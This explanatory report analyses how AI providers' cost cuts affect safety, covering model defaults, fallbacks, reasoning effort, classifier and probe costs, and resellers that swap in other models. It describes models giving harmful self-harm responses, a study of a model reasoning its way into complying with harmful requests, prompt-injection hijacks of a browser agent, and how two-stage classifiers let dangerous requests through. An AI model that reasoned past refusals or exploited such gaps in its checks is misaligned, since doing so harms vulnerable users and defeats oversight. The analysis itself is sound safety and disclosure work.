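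In the most relevant test, software simulates a user in a long conversation and adapts to the model's answers. The table shows the share of the model's messages that broke OpenAI's policies, which is 100% minus the compliance rate OpenAI reports.

| Messages that broke policy (%) | Sol (July) | Terra (July) | Luna (July) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | Sol (August) | Luna (August) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
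| Self-harm | 14.4 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 4.7 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Mental health | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The first three columns come from the July card and the last three from the August card. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards, because its tests and grading change. It also built the conversations around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

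Luna did slightly better than Sol on self-harm and emotional reliance in both releases, and slightly worse on mental health. Terra had the best scores on self-harm and emotional reliance in July. These results do not suggest that a cheaper model in the same family must be less safe for a person in distress. In August, though, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most chats use. Sol might do better than Luna at a higher setting, but free users cannot use Sol at that setting.

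On this test, Luna broke policy in 8.9% of its messages about self-harm, compared with 3.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free users had before. The rate for Sol, which paying users get, was 9.9%, so the price of the model doesn't explain the decline in safety. OpenAI called Sol's decline on self-harm statistically significant, but said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments and would investigate why the results differed.

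OpenAI also ran a simpler test that checked only the final answer in a fixed conversation about self-harm. That test alone would not have revealed the problem, because the failure rates were similar, at 6.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant, 6.6% for Sol and 6.8% for Luna.

Luna looked better than GPT-5.5 Instant in other respects. On difficult medical, legal and financial questions, its answers contained a factual error about 62% less often. On a test of health questions for clinicians, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4, Luna 44.1 and Sol 54.0. Free users could notice that general quality had improved, though it was still lower than what paying users got, but they probably could not notice that results on simulated conversations about self-harm had worsened.

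For some kinds of work, the smaller model was clearly less safe. In July, OpenAI tested whether the models could complete computer tasks without overwriting a user's own changes. Sol avoided overwriting them in 83% of cases, Terra in 81% and Luna in 73%. A developer who chooses Luna to save money on coding takes on more risk of losing data, but the loss is their own and they have a good chance of noticing it.

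It is harder to establish whether the December 2025 default was less safe. OpenAI defended it by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. Neither 2026 card includes that model in its tables, but other fast models did poorly on the self-harm simulation. GPT-5.3 Instant broke policy in 18.4% of its messages and the original GPT-5.5 Instant in 16.1%, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 2.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The fast models' figures come from the August card and the reasoning models' from the July card, so changes in the test may account for part of the gap. The gap is still large enough to suggest that free users were less well protected by default for part of early 2026.

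Two updates then lowered GPT-5.5 Instant's rate from 16.1% to 3.3% by June. A fast model can evidently become much safer without the cost of long reasoning on every message, if the developer trains it for safety and checks that the next model hasn't regressed.

For GPT-6, News Wire describes the teen safety results in OpenAI's system card as mixed, with regressions on some tests.

### Fallback at a usage limit

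ChatGPT can also switch users to a cheaper model when they send too many messages. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which took over when users reached their limit on GPT-5.5 Instant and did not appear in ChatGPT's model menu. OpenAI reported that it had better tone, stronger personalization and fewer factual problems than the previous mini, but neither of the summer's system cards includes it in the table on self-harm and emotional reliance. This model needs those tests because people who talk to ChatGPT for hours in distress are more likely than most to reach a limit.

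Free users can now have unlimited ordinary text conversations with Luna. Previously, they got GPT-5.5 Instant until they reached a limit, then the mini. For heavy users, the cheaper default may be an improvement over that mix of models.

Even subscribers to the $200 Pro plan have a weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro. When they reach it, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 with medium reasoning.

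### DeepSeek's plan to replace V4 Pro

A company that retires a model must also choose a fallback. When OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in June 2026, it let users continue their GPT-4.5 conversations with GPT-5.5. A replacement is more disruptive for customers who build software on a model, because their products depend on how that particular model behaves.

DeepSeek (2026) announced in September that it was phasing out V4 Pro. From September 14 until it released V4.1 Pro, it would send all V4 Pro requests to the cheaper V4.1 Flash and charge the Flash price. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) lists that price as 4 yuan per million output tokens at off-peak hours and 8 yuan at peak hours. The Flash price was about a third of V4 Pro's, according to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026).

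DeepSeek never carried out this plan. Its *Change Log* (2026) states that the company decided "in response to user demand" to keep offering V4 Pro after September 14, with billing unchanged. It did retire the older V4 Flash and temporarily sends requests for that model to V4.1 Flash.

DeepSeek claimed in an email to customers, reproduced in lionkor's *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)* (2026), that V4.1 Flash had "comprehensively surpassed" V4 Pro on all key metrics. DeepSeek's own published scores mostly support this. V4.1 Flash did better on several coding tests, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, it scored 36.8% without tools (39.1% on the text-only questions), compared with 42.7% for V4 Pro. The change log entries for the two models list many capability scores but no refusal rates, so a customer couldn't tell whether the replacement was as safe.

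The AI Downside quotes developers who objected to DeepSeek's plan to switch them to a cheaper model. One, who runs education software, said that each new model follows safety instructions somewhat differently and therefore needs another content review. The downstream firm bears the cost of that review, even if the cheaper model is better. DeepSeek would have passed on at least part of its saving through a lower price. It also announced the switch in advance, so customers could object before it took effect, and they got it reversed. They could not have done this if the company had switched models silently.

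### Pinned versions and aliases

A software customer can request a model by a pinned version or an alias. A pinned version refers to one fixed set of weights, often identified by a date, while an alias refers to whatever version the provider currently assigns to it. In February 2026, OpenAI changed the model behind the alias "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" to give it a more measured tone, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports.

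Some aliases, such as "deepseek-v4-pro", look like the names of particular models. In August, DeepSeek replaced the preview version behind that name with the finished one and told customers that the same name would give them the latest version. The name "deepseek-chat" has referred to a long series of models since 2024, from V2 to the non-thinking mode of V4 Flash. On October 17, DeepSeek also updated the weights behind "deepseek-flash" without changing the name or the price.

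The results of a safety test run on an alias may therefore apply to a model that the alias no longer points to. Pinning a version keeps the weights fixed, but the provider could still change their precision, the system prompt or the safety checks unless a contract prevents it. DeepSeek publishes the weights of V4.1 Flash, so a customer with enough hardware can run the model and control the whole configuration. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model with vLLM's software, lists the September and October weights as separate downloads.

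Pinning a version also has a safety drawback, because the customer misses later improvements. A customer who kept the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant would have missed the large improvement in its answers on mental health that October. Downstream firms are better off if they can pin a version, test its successor alongside it and switch when they are satisfied, but the provider then has to run both models for a while, which uses chips that could serve other customers.

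### When the weaker model is the safer choice

Sometimes a provider offers a less capable model because a safety check has blocked the stronger one. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol stricter safeguards against cyberattacks, which blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledged that they would also obstruct harmless work, so ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, let users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

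This fallback gives an innocent developer a somewhat worse answer instead of none, while limiting an attacker to help from a model that is less good at attacking. It probably also costs OpenAI less per answer, so it can save money and reduce the risk to strangers at the same time. A person in distress, however, needs a model that understands the conversation and responds with care, so the September 2025 routing sent emotional conversations to what was then one of OpenAI's more expensive models. The right fallback depends on whether the danger comes from the model's mistakes or from its abilities.

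A weaker model is safer against misuse only if it lacks the dangerous skill or has adequate safeguards. OpenAI rates all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity, but in its July card it mentions a new kind of safety classifier only for Sol and Terra. Some people also seek out less well guarded models, as Anthropic says Zhipu's staff did. A provider that sends blocked requests to an older or cheaper model needs to test how that model handles them, since they are far more likely to be dangerous than its usual traffic.

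## The cut in Claude Code's default reasoning effort, March to April 2026

A provider can also save money by having the same model reason less. Providers bill reasoning tokens at the same rate as answer tokens. At Opus's $25 per million output tokens, a task that takes 4,000 fewer reasoning tokens costs 10 cents less.

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, a tool for developers that reads, writes and runs code with little supervision. Users complained for weeks that the tool had become worse. On April 23, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to this cut and two other changes. None of the three changes altered the models' weights or affected customers who sent requests directly to Anthropic's API.

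### Three changes in seven weeks

| Change | Dates in Anthropic's account | Purpose | Loss of quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits, fewer tokens | Expected, but underestimated |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper, faster return to a session | Caused by a bug |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | April 16 to 20 | Shorter answers | Missed in testing |

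Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and it used a lot of tokens. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company knew it was giving up some quality. It later called this "the wrong tradeoff."

The cut also lasted longer for some customers than Anthropic's account suggests. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the April 7 reversal covered customers with API keys or cloud accounts and those on Team and Enterprise plans. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans stayed at medium effort on the 4.6 models until the week of April 20, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117* lists their change in version 2.1.117, although Anthropic's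 account describes all three issues as resolved in version 2.1.116.

The second change was meant to save money on idle sessions. Anthropic caches recent conversations so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again on every turn, but it clears the cache after a session has been inactive for a while. A developer who then returns to a long session pays for all of it to be processed again. At the prices that Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists for that later model, reading 900,000 tokens from the cache costs 18 cents, while processing them again costs $3.60.

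Anthropic planned to shorten sessions left idle for more than an hour by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned. A bug made Claude Code delete it again on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. Each deletion also made the cache useless for the next request, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits so quickly. The repeated deletion was clearly unintended, since it used computing power that the change was supposed to save.

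The third change was a deliberate attempt to save on output. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls (steps such as reading a file or running a command) and usually at most 100 in a final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

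### Whether scarce computing power was the reason

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, reported widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company had announced fewer large data center deals than some rivals, suffered outages and tightened usage limits at busy hours. OpenAI's revenue chief wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough capacity, though a competitor's view deserves some caution.

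Anthropic denied that limited computing power caused the cut in effort, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). It also said in its April account that it never intentionally degrades its models. But it told Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, especially at peak hours (Nolan, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, 2026).

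Saving tokens was one purpose of the cut. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News as bcherny that medium effort was a "sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve" for most users. It is less clear whose cost he meant. When a customer pays by the token, less reasoning saves the customer money and reduces Anthropic's revenue. A subscriber pays a flat fee for a limited amount of use, so less reasoning makes the allowance last longer and lowers Anthropic's cost of serving that subscriber.

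Anthropic restored high effort in an order consistent with concern about its own costs. Customers with API keys, who pay by the token, were among the first to get it back, while Pro and Max subscribers waited about two more weeks. But subscribers also benefit most from a setting that makes their allowance last longer, so the delay fits Anthropic's explanation too.

Some evidence counts against the theory that a shortage forced Anthropic to make a hidden cut. Anthropic announced the new default in its release notes and in a message inside Claude Code, though many users missed it. It also rationed use openly. On March 26, an employee announced that subscribers would reach their five-hour limits faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time, to "manage growing demand." He expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would otherwise have avoided, VentureBeat reports. And Anthropic restored high effort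 in April, when the new capacity it had arranged with Amazon and Google was still months away. Either the shortage was not severe enough to require the cut, or customers' anger had become a bigger problem for Anthropic than the computing power that high effort required.

The claim about never degrading models is true of the weights but misleading about the product, because Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort expecting somewhat worse results. Only internal records from before March 4 could show whether a shortage of chips influenced that decision.

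### How users noticed before the company did

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, published the most detailed complaint on April 2. She analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had started to read less code before editing it and to stop too early more often.

Cherny disputed Laurenzo's estimate that reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. Anthropic had begun hiding the reasoning from users, so their saved sessions no longer contained all of it. This objection applies less to her evidence about what Claude did, such as how much it read before editing. The estimated drop came before the cut in effort, although on February 9 Anthropic had started letting Opus 4.6 decide how long to think.

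Some of the other evidence was weak. In one widely shared benchmark result, Opus 4.6's score fell from 83.3% to 68.3%, but the first test had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. Axios also mentions habituation, in which people notice more flaws in a new tool as it stops impressing them.

Anthropic started investigating in early March but couldn't reproduce the problems at first. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like the normal mix of feedback. Many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. The bug got past human and automated code review and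 several kinds of tests, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

Afterwards, Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits and said more of its staff would use the public build. It promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to introduce changes gradually if they might reduce intelligence. It said users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had made the fixes possible.

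### Why complaints protect coding quality better than safety

Developers who use Claude Code all day can see whether the code it writes works, and they can switch to a rival such as OpenAI's Codex. Several told Fortune or wrote online that they had canceled their subscriptions. Under the decision rule described earlier, the cut was not worth keeping because both the chance that users would notice and the loss of profit were high.

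Even such customers were a slow check on the cut. One developer on Hacker News lost about a day's work before learning that the default had changed. Anthropic added notices about the effort setting, but most users still left it at medium. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who said that people working with the tool notice bad output, but in an automated pipeline it may stay hidden until "3 tasks downstream."

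These customers would be very unlikely to notice an increase in rare harms. Suppose that a developer sends 100 requests a day and that less reasoning lowers the share of good answers from 90% to 85%. The developer gets five more bad answers a day and will probably notice within a week. Suppose less reasoning also raises the chance of serious harm by 1 in 10 million per request, as in the earlier invented example. The developer would then expect one additional case about every 270 years, and might not hear of it if the victim were a stranger.

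Insecure code is easier to detect than most safety failures, but someone has to check for it. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, and warned that novices would put serious defects into working software. Part of the harm would then fall on the people whose data that software holds. Tests by Veracode, a security company, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and about 30% for OpenAI's models. Veracode compared different models rather than effort settings, so its results can't show whether the March cut made code less secure.

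Anthropic's account covers intelligence, waiting time and token use, but not whether the company checked how medium effort affected refusals or resistance to attack. Anthropic may have run these checks, but its customers' complaints gave it no reason to report the results.

### Whether less reasoning makes a model less safe

Few published tests compare the same model at several effort settings, and their results vary with the kind of danger. More reasoning helps most when the harm in a request is hard to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) broke harmful requests into fragments that the model had to piece together. With the shortest prompts, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, responded safely 72% of the time at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. In most of the unsafe answers at low effort, the model had combined the fragments correctly but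 failed to recognize the result as harmful.

Going from high to medium effort, as Anthropic did, made almost no difference there. But averaged across prompts of different lengths, the share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Coding sessions are often very long, so these averages are probably a better guide to the risk in a tool like Claude Code, if Claude models behave like gpt-oss at all.

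For other requests, additional reasoning does little. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's decision to refuse or comply is strongly encoded at the start of its reasoning, and that later reasoning often has limited influence on it. This is compatible with the results on fragments, because a model cannot decide to refuse a request before it has worked out what the request is for. Reasoning also fails to protect against some deliberate attacks. In *Strong but Brittle* (2025), two kinds of attack on gpt-oss models succeeded more than 85% of the time at every effort setting.

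Reasoning can even lead a model to comply with a harmful request. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studied s1.1-7B, a small open model whose developers had trained it further on math reasoning. The model could recognize at first that a request was harmful, then reason its way to seeing it as less harmful, and answer it. The paper examined 102 cases in which a single sentence of reasoning had this effect, keeping everything before that sentence the same. This is good evidence about how such failures happen, but math training had already made this model more compliant, so the study doesn't show that raising the effort setting of a commercial model would make it less safe.

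Coding and browsing agents may also encounter files or web pages in which an attacker has planted instructions. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, includes tests of this in 129 browser environments. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, with reasoning on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. Turning reasoning off reduced the rate with safeguards to zero. The safeguards made a far larger difference than turning reasoning off. That half-point difference is too small to conclude much from about reasoning in general, but it gives no sign that reasoning was protecting the model.

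*ANTHROPIC CVP — RUN 5* (2026), from a little-known security site called Sunglasses, used the same model and effort settings as the March cut. It tried 13 attack prompts on Opus 4.6 at medium effort and again at high, and found no failures at either setting. In *ANTHROPIC CVP — RUN 6* (2026), Opus 4.7 got the same verdict at all three effort settings tested on 12 of the 13 prompts, and the one difference was not a security failure. These results are evidence only against large effects. With no failures in 13 attempts, the true failure rate at medium effort could still be as high as about 21%, at the 95% confidence level.

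Results at one effort setting also may not apply to the next model. Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default for software customers, while Opus 5 ran at high. But Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same setting, so customers can't tell from the lower default whether the new model reasons less than the old one. Anthropic advises customers to repeat their tests of the effort settings when they switch models.

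## The running cost of safety classifiers

Besides lowering reasoning effort to save tokens on answers, a provider can save on the safety classifiers that check requests and answers. Most of the repairs described so far are one-time costs, such as the computing time to retrain a quantized model, but a classifier runs on every request, so its cost grows with use.

### Separate models and probes

The simplest classifier is a second, usually smaller, language model that reads the user's text, and often the answer too, and judges whether it is dangerous. OpenAI released an open one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists the smaller version at 7.5 cents per million tokens read and 30 cents per million written. If a user sends 3,000 tokens, the model answers with 1,000, and the classifier reads all of this and writes 200 tokens of its own, the check costs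 0.036 cents. This is a much heavier burden for a company that sells cheap tokens. It is less than 1% of the 5 cents Anthropic charges for a 1,000-token answer from Fable, but about 40% of the 0.087 cents DeepSeek charges for one from V4-Pro.

A probe avoids most of this cost. While a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, its activations, and normally discards them afterwards. A probe reuses them. In its simplest form it computes

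score = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from harmful and harmless examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A high score suggests that the text is dangerous.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

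Commercial endpoints don't give customers the activations, so a downstream firm that wants its own check on a closed model has to pay for a separate classifier.

### How Anthropic cut the cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The first version, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. An improved version, aimed only at chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It also added 23.7% to the cost of inference. For a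 request that costs one cent to serve, that is about $0.0024, slightly more than the $0.002 saving in the earlier invented example.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote that these costs had limited the system's practical use, and they improved it in three steps. The table compares each step with their rebuilt version of the original system, with that version's cost set at 100. The last column shows how often paid testers found a serious weakness.

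| System | Relative cost | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 test queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

Checking the request and answer together seemed to improve protection but raised the cost by half. In the second step, a classifier about a third the size of the main one screened every exchange and passed roughly 10% on to the main one. Together with a newer main classifier and more efficient software, this screening cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The newer main classifier alone cut the cost threefold, so less than half of the saving in this step came from checking in two stages.

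In the third step, a probe replaced the small classifier and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier. The main classifier would cost about 50 on the table's scale if it processed all traffic. Processing 5.5% costs about 2.8, which is most of the remaining cost of 3.5.

The improvement in protection is less certain than the saving. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the rebuilt original and one in the final system, but they made far fewer attempts on the final system. If they had found weaknesses at the same rate per attempt as in the original, they would have found about four in the final system. These numbers are too small to establish that the cheaper system protects better, though they give no sign that it protects worse.

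Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. This fits the other figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model.

Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two rates were measured differently. The rebuilt original refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The 0.05% rate amounts to 500,000 refusals per billion requests. Some of these appear to be refusals of dangerous requests, but most are probably mistaken.

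### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Checking every request with a model as capable as the one answering it could double the cost of inference, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares several probes, developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a separate classifier. The probe the researchers selected cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash.

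| Error rate (%) | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Short harmful requests missed | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Harmful conversations of several turns missed | 26.3 | 13.5 |

Neither is better at everything. Kramár and colleagues set the probe's threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and they wanted to flag almost no ordinary requests. But a false-alarm rate of 0.7% is too high for a probe that refuses requests on its own. If 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier example, the probe flags more than 70 harmless requests for each dangerous one it catches.

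The researchers therefore used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, which implies Flash processed only about 2% of requests. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

Probes that cost almost nothing to run can still differ in accuracy. One that averaged its scores over the whole text had a weighted error of 6.2%, compared with 2.6% for the selected probe.

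### What two stages cost and what they miss

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give a formula for the cost of a two-stage check:

total cost = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first check costs 0.5% of inference and sees everything. It passes 5% of requests to a second check that would cost 25% of inference if it read them all. The total is

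0.5% + 0.05 × 25% = 1.75%.

The two classifiers together catch a dangerous request only if both flag it. If the first flags 95% of dangerous requests and the second flags 98% of those, together they catch about 93%. Running the second on every request would catch 98% but cost 14 times as much. If the same 1.75% of inference cost went to random spot checks instead, the second classifier could check only 7% of all requests and would catch about 7% of the dangerous ones.

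A provider on a tighter budget can raise the first check's threshold so that it sends fewer requests to the second check. More of the dangerous requests then fall below the threshold and never reach the second check.

| Share passed on | Caught by first check | Caught by both | Missed | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97% | 95% | 5% | 3.00% |
| 5% | 95% | 93% | 7% | 1.75% |
| 2% | 88% | 86% | 14% | 1.00% |
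| 1% | 78% | 76% | 24% | 0.75% |

Going from 5% to 1% saves one percentage point of inference cost but more than triples the number of dangerous requests missed. Further cuts save very little because the first check still costs 0.5%.

A real pair can do better than this multiplication suggests. The first check also removes many harmless requests that the second would have refused, so the provider can make the second stricter without refusing more harmless requests overall. Anthropic's system also combines the two scores for the exchanges it passes on, which helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, the best two-stage systems cut the cost by more than a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy. But when the first stage passed on too few exchanges, the pair could do worse than the first stage alone.

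### Cheaper protection, or less of it

Anthropic's case shows that cost pressure can lead to cheaper protection that appears to work as well. Providers also have less reason to remove protection when it is cheaper. Suppose again that a request costs one cent to serve, that each percentage point of additional harmful compliance causes $0.005 of expected harm per request, and that the model itself refuses 85% of dangerous requests, so the classifier matters only for the other 15%.

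| If the provider removes the check | Single check costing 25% | Two-stage check costing 1.75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving per request | $0.0025 | $0.000175 |
| Rise in harmful compliance | 14.7 points | 14.0 points |
| Expected harm per request | $0.074 | $0.070 |
| Removal pays if λ is below | 3.4% | 0.25% |

A provider that bears 1% of the harm would profit from removing the expensive check but not the cheap one. Its share of the harm, λ, may be even lower for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

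Customers complain when a classifier blocks a harmless question but not when it misses a dangerous one, so their complaints can push a provider to check less. In the earlier decision rule, the risk of losing customers was a reason not to cut safety checks, but with classifiers it can be a reason to cut them.

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the biology classifier on Fable 5 so that 85% fewer biology questions triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026). Anthropic said the classifier had become better at telling harmless questions from risky ones. A looser threshold would also reduce switches, and readers could tell the two explanations apart only by knowing the rate of missed dangerous requests.

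A provider can also reduce its checks after a model's release. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI often starts with strict policies and a lot of computing power, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. It uses small classifiers to choose what its more expensive safety model reviews, and sometimes runs that review in the background so users don't have to wait.

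These are reasonable ways to run a service, and a provider that finds a risk to be small should spend less on guarding against it. But a provider that was short of chips could make the same adjustments, and outsiders would see no difference. Nothing OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has published on this subject shows that the company weakened its checks to save money.

### Open weights and Moonshot's data removal

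Whoever hosts a model with published weights decides whether to run any classifiers. OpenAI's open classifier doesn't change this, because developers decide "how, if at all" to use its verdicts. Hosts that sell the same open model compete largely on price and speed, so a host that pays to run a classifier is at a disadvantage.

A developer can instead try to leave a dangerous skill out of the model. Moonshot says it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, to limit misuse of the open weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

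| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the data adds nothing to the cost of a request, and a host can't switch the removal off as it could switch off a classifier. But the removal undid only about a sixth of the gain since K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training on top, so the removal probably left K3's knowledge in place. An attacker can also use DeepSeek's model, which did slightly better on the test.

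The removal is also less precise than a classifier because it takes the same skill away from people who look for flaws in order to fix them. Moonshot cannot change it in copies that people have already downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, warns that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

### What providers disclose about their checks

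Anthropic gives the most detail. It says its probe screens all traffic, and its paper reports that about 5.5% went on to the second classifier. That figure comes from a December 2025 test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and covers only the weapons classifiers. Google DeepMind says it has put probes into public versions of Gemini, but the main text of its paper doesn't give the share of traffic they check. OpenAI's 16% is a share of computing power in some launches, so we can't tell from it how many requests its safety model reviewed.

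Even a promise to screen all traffic is weak evidence of protection. In the invented example, the first check screens every request in every row of the table, but in the last row the two checks together miss 24% of the dangerous ones. A customer or regulator would also need to know the share of requests passed to the second check and the share of dangerous requests missed, both measured on the configuration the provider is currently running.

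## Resellers that deliver a different model from the one advertised

Safety tests on a model are of little use to a customer whose requests go to a different model. This can happen when the customer buys from a reseller, which claims to pass requests on to a well-known model. A reseller that secretly sends GPT-5 requests to a small open model saves most of the cost of GPT-5 and can still charge for it.

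### Seventeen services in 187 papers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, first posted in March 2026) audited unofficial resellers, which it calls shadow APIs. These resellers sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where OpenAI and Google don't offer it. The resellers use their own credentials and don't say where they send the requests.

The researchers started with papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, 2,113 of which had public code. They found 92 projects that called a commercial language model, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' network addresses, collected new addresses from the projects they found, and repeated this until they found no more. This led them to 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

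Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services have since closed. A customer who suffered a loss would have trouble finding anyone to sue, so the share of harm that these resellers bear, λ, is probably close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues chose three services, which they call A, E and H, because they were popular, open to the public and offered all the models needed for the comparison. They tested eight models at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints, from September to December 2025. The researchers do not extend the results to the other 14 services.

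### What the three services delivered

The identity test, LLMmap, sends a model a fixed set of questions, turns the answers into a numerical fingerprint and finds the closest match in a database of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Three more endpoints matched the advertised model, but much less closely than the official version did.

| Sold as | Closest match | Endpoints |
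| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the reasoning | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An older version of the same model | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | The larger GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | The larger GPT-5 | 1 |

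In the last four cases, the closest match is a newer or larger model, which a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to choose. These mismatches may be errors in the test or in the reseller's routing.

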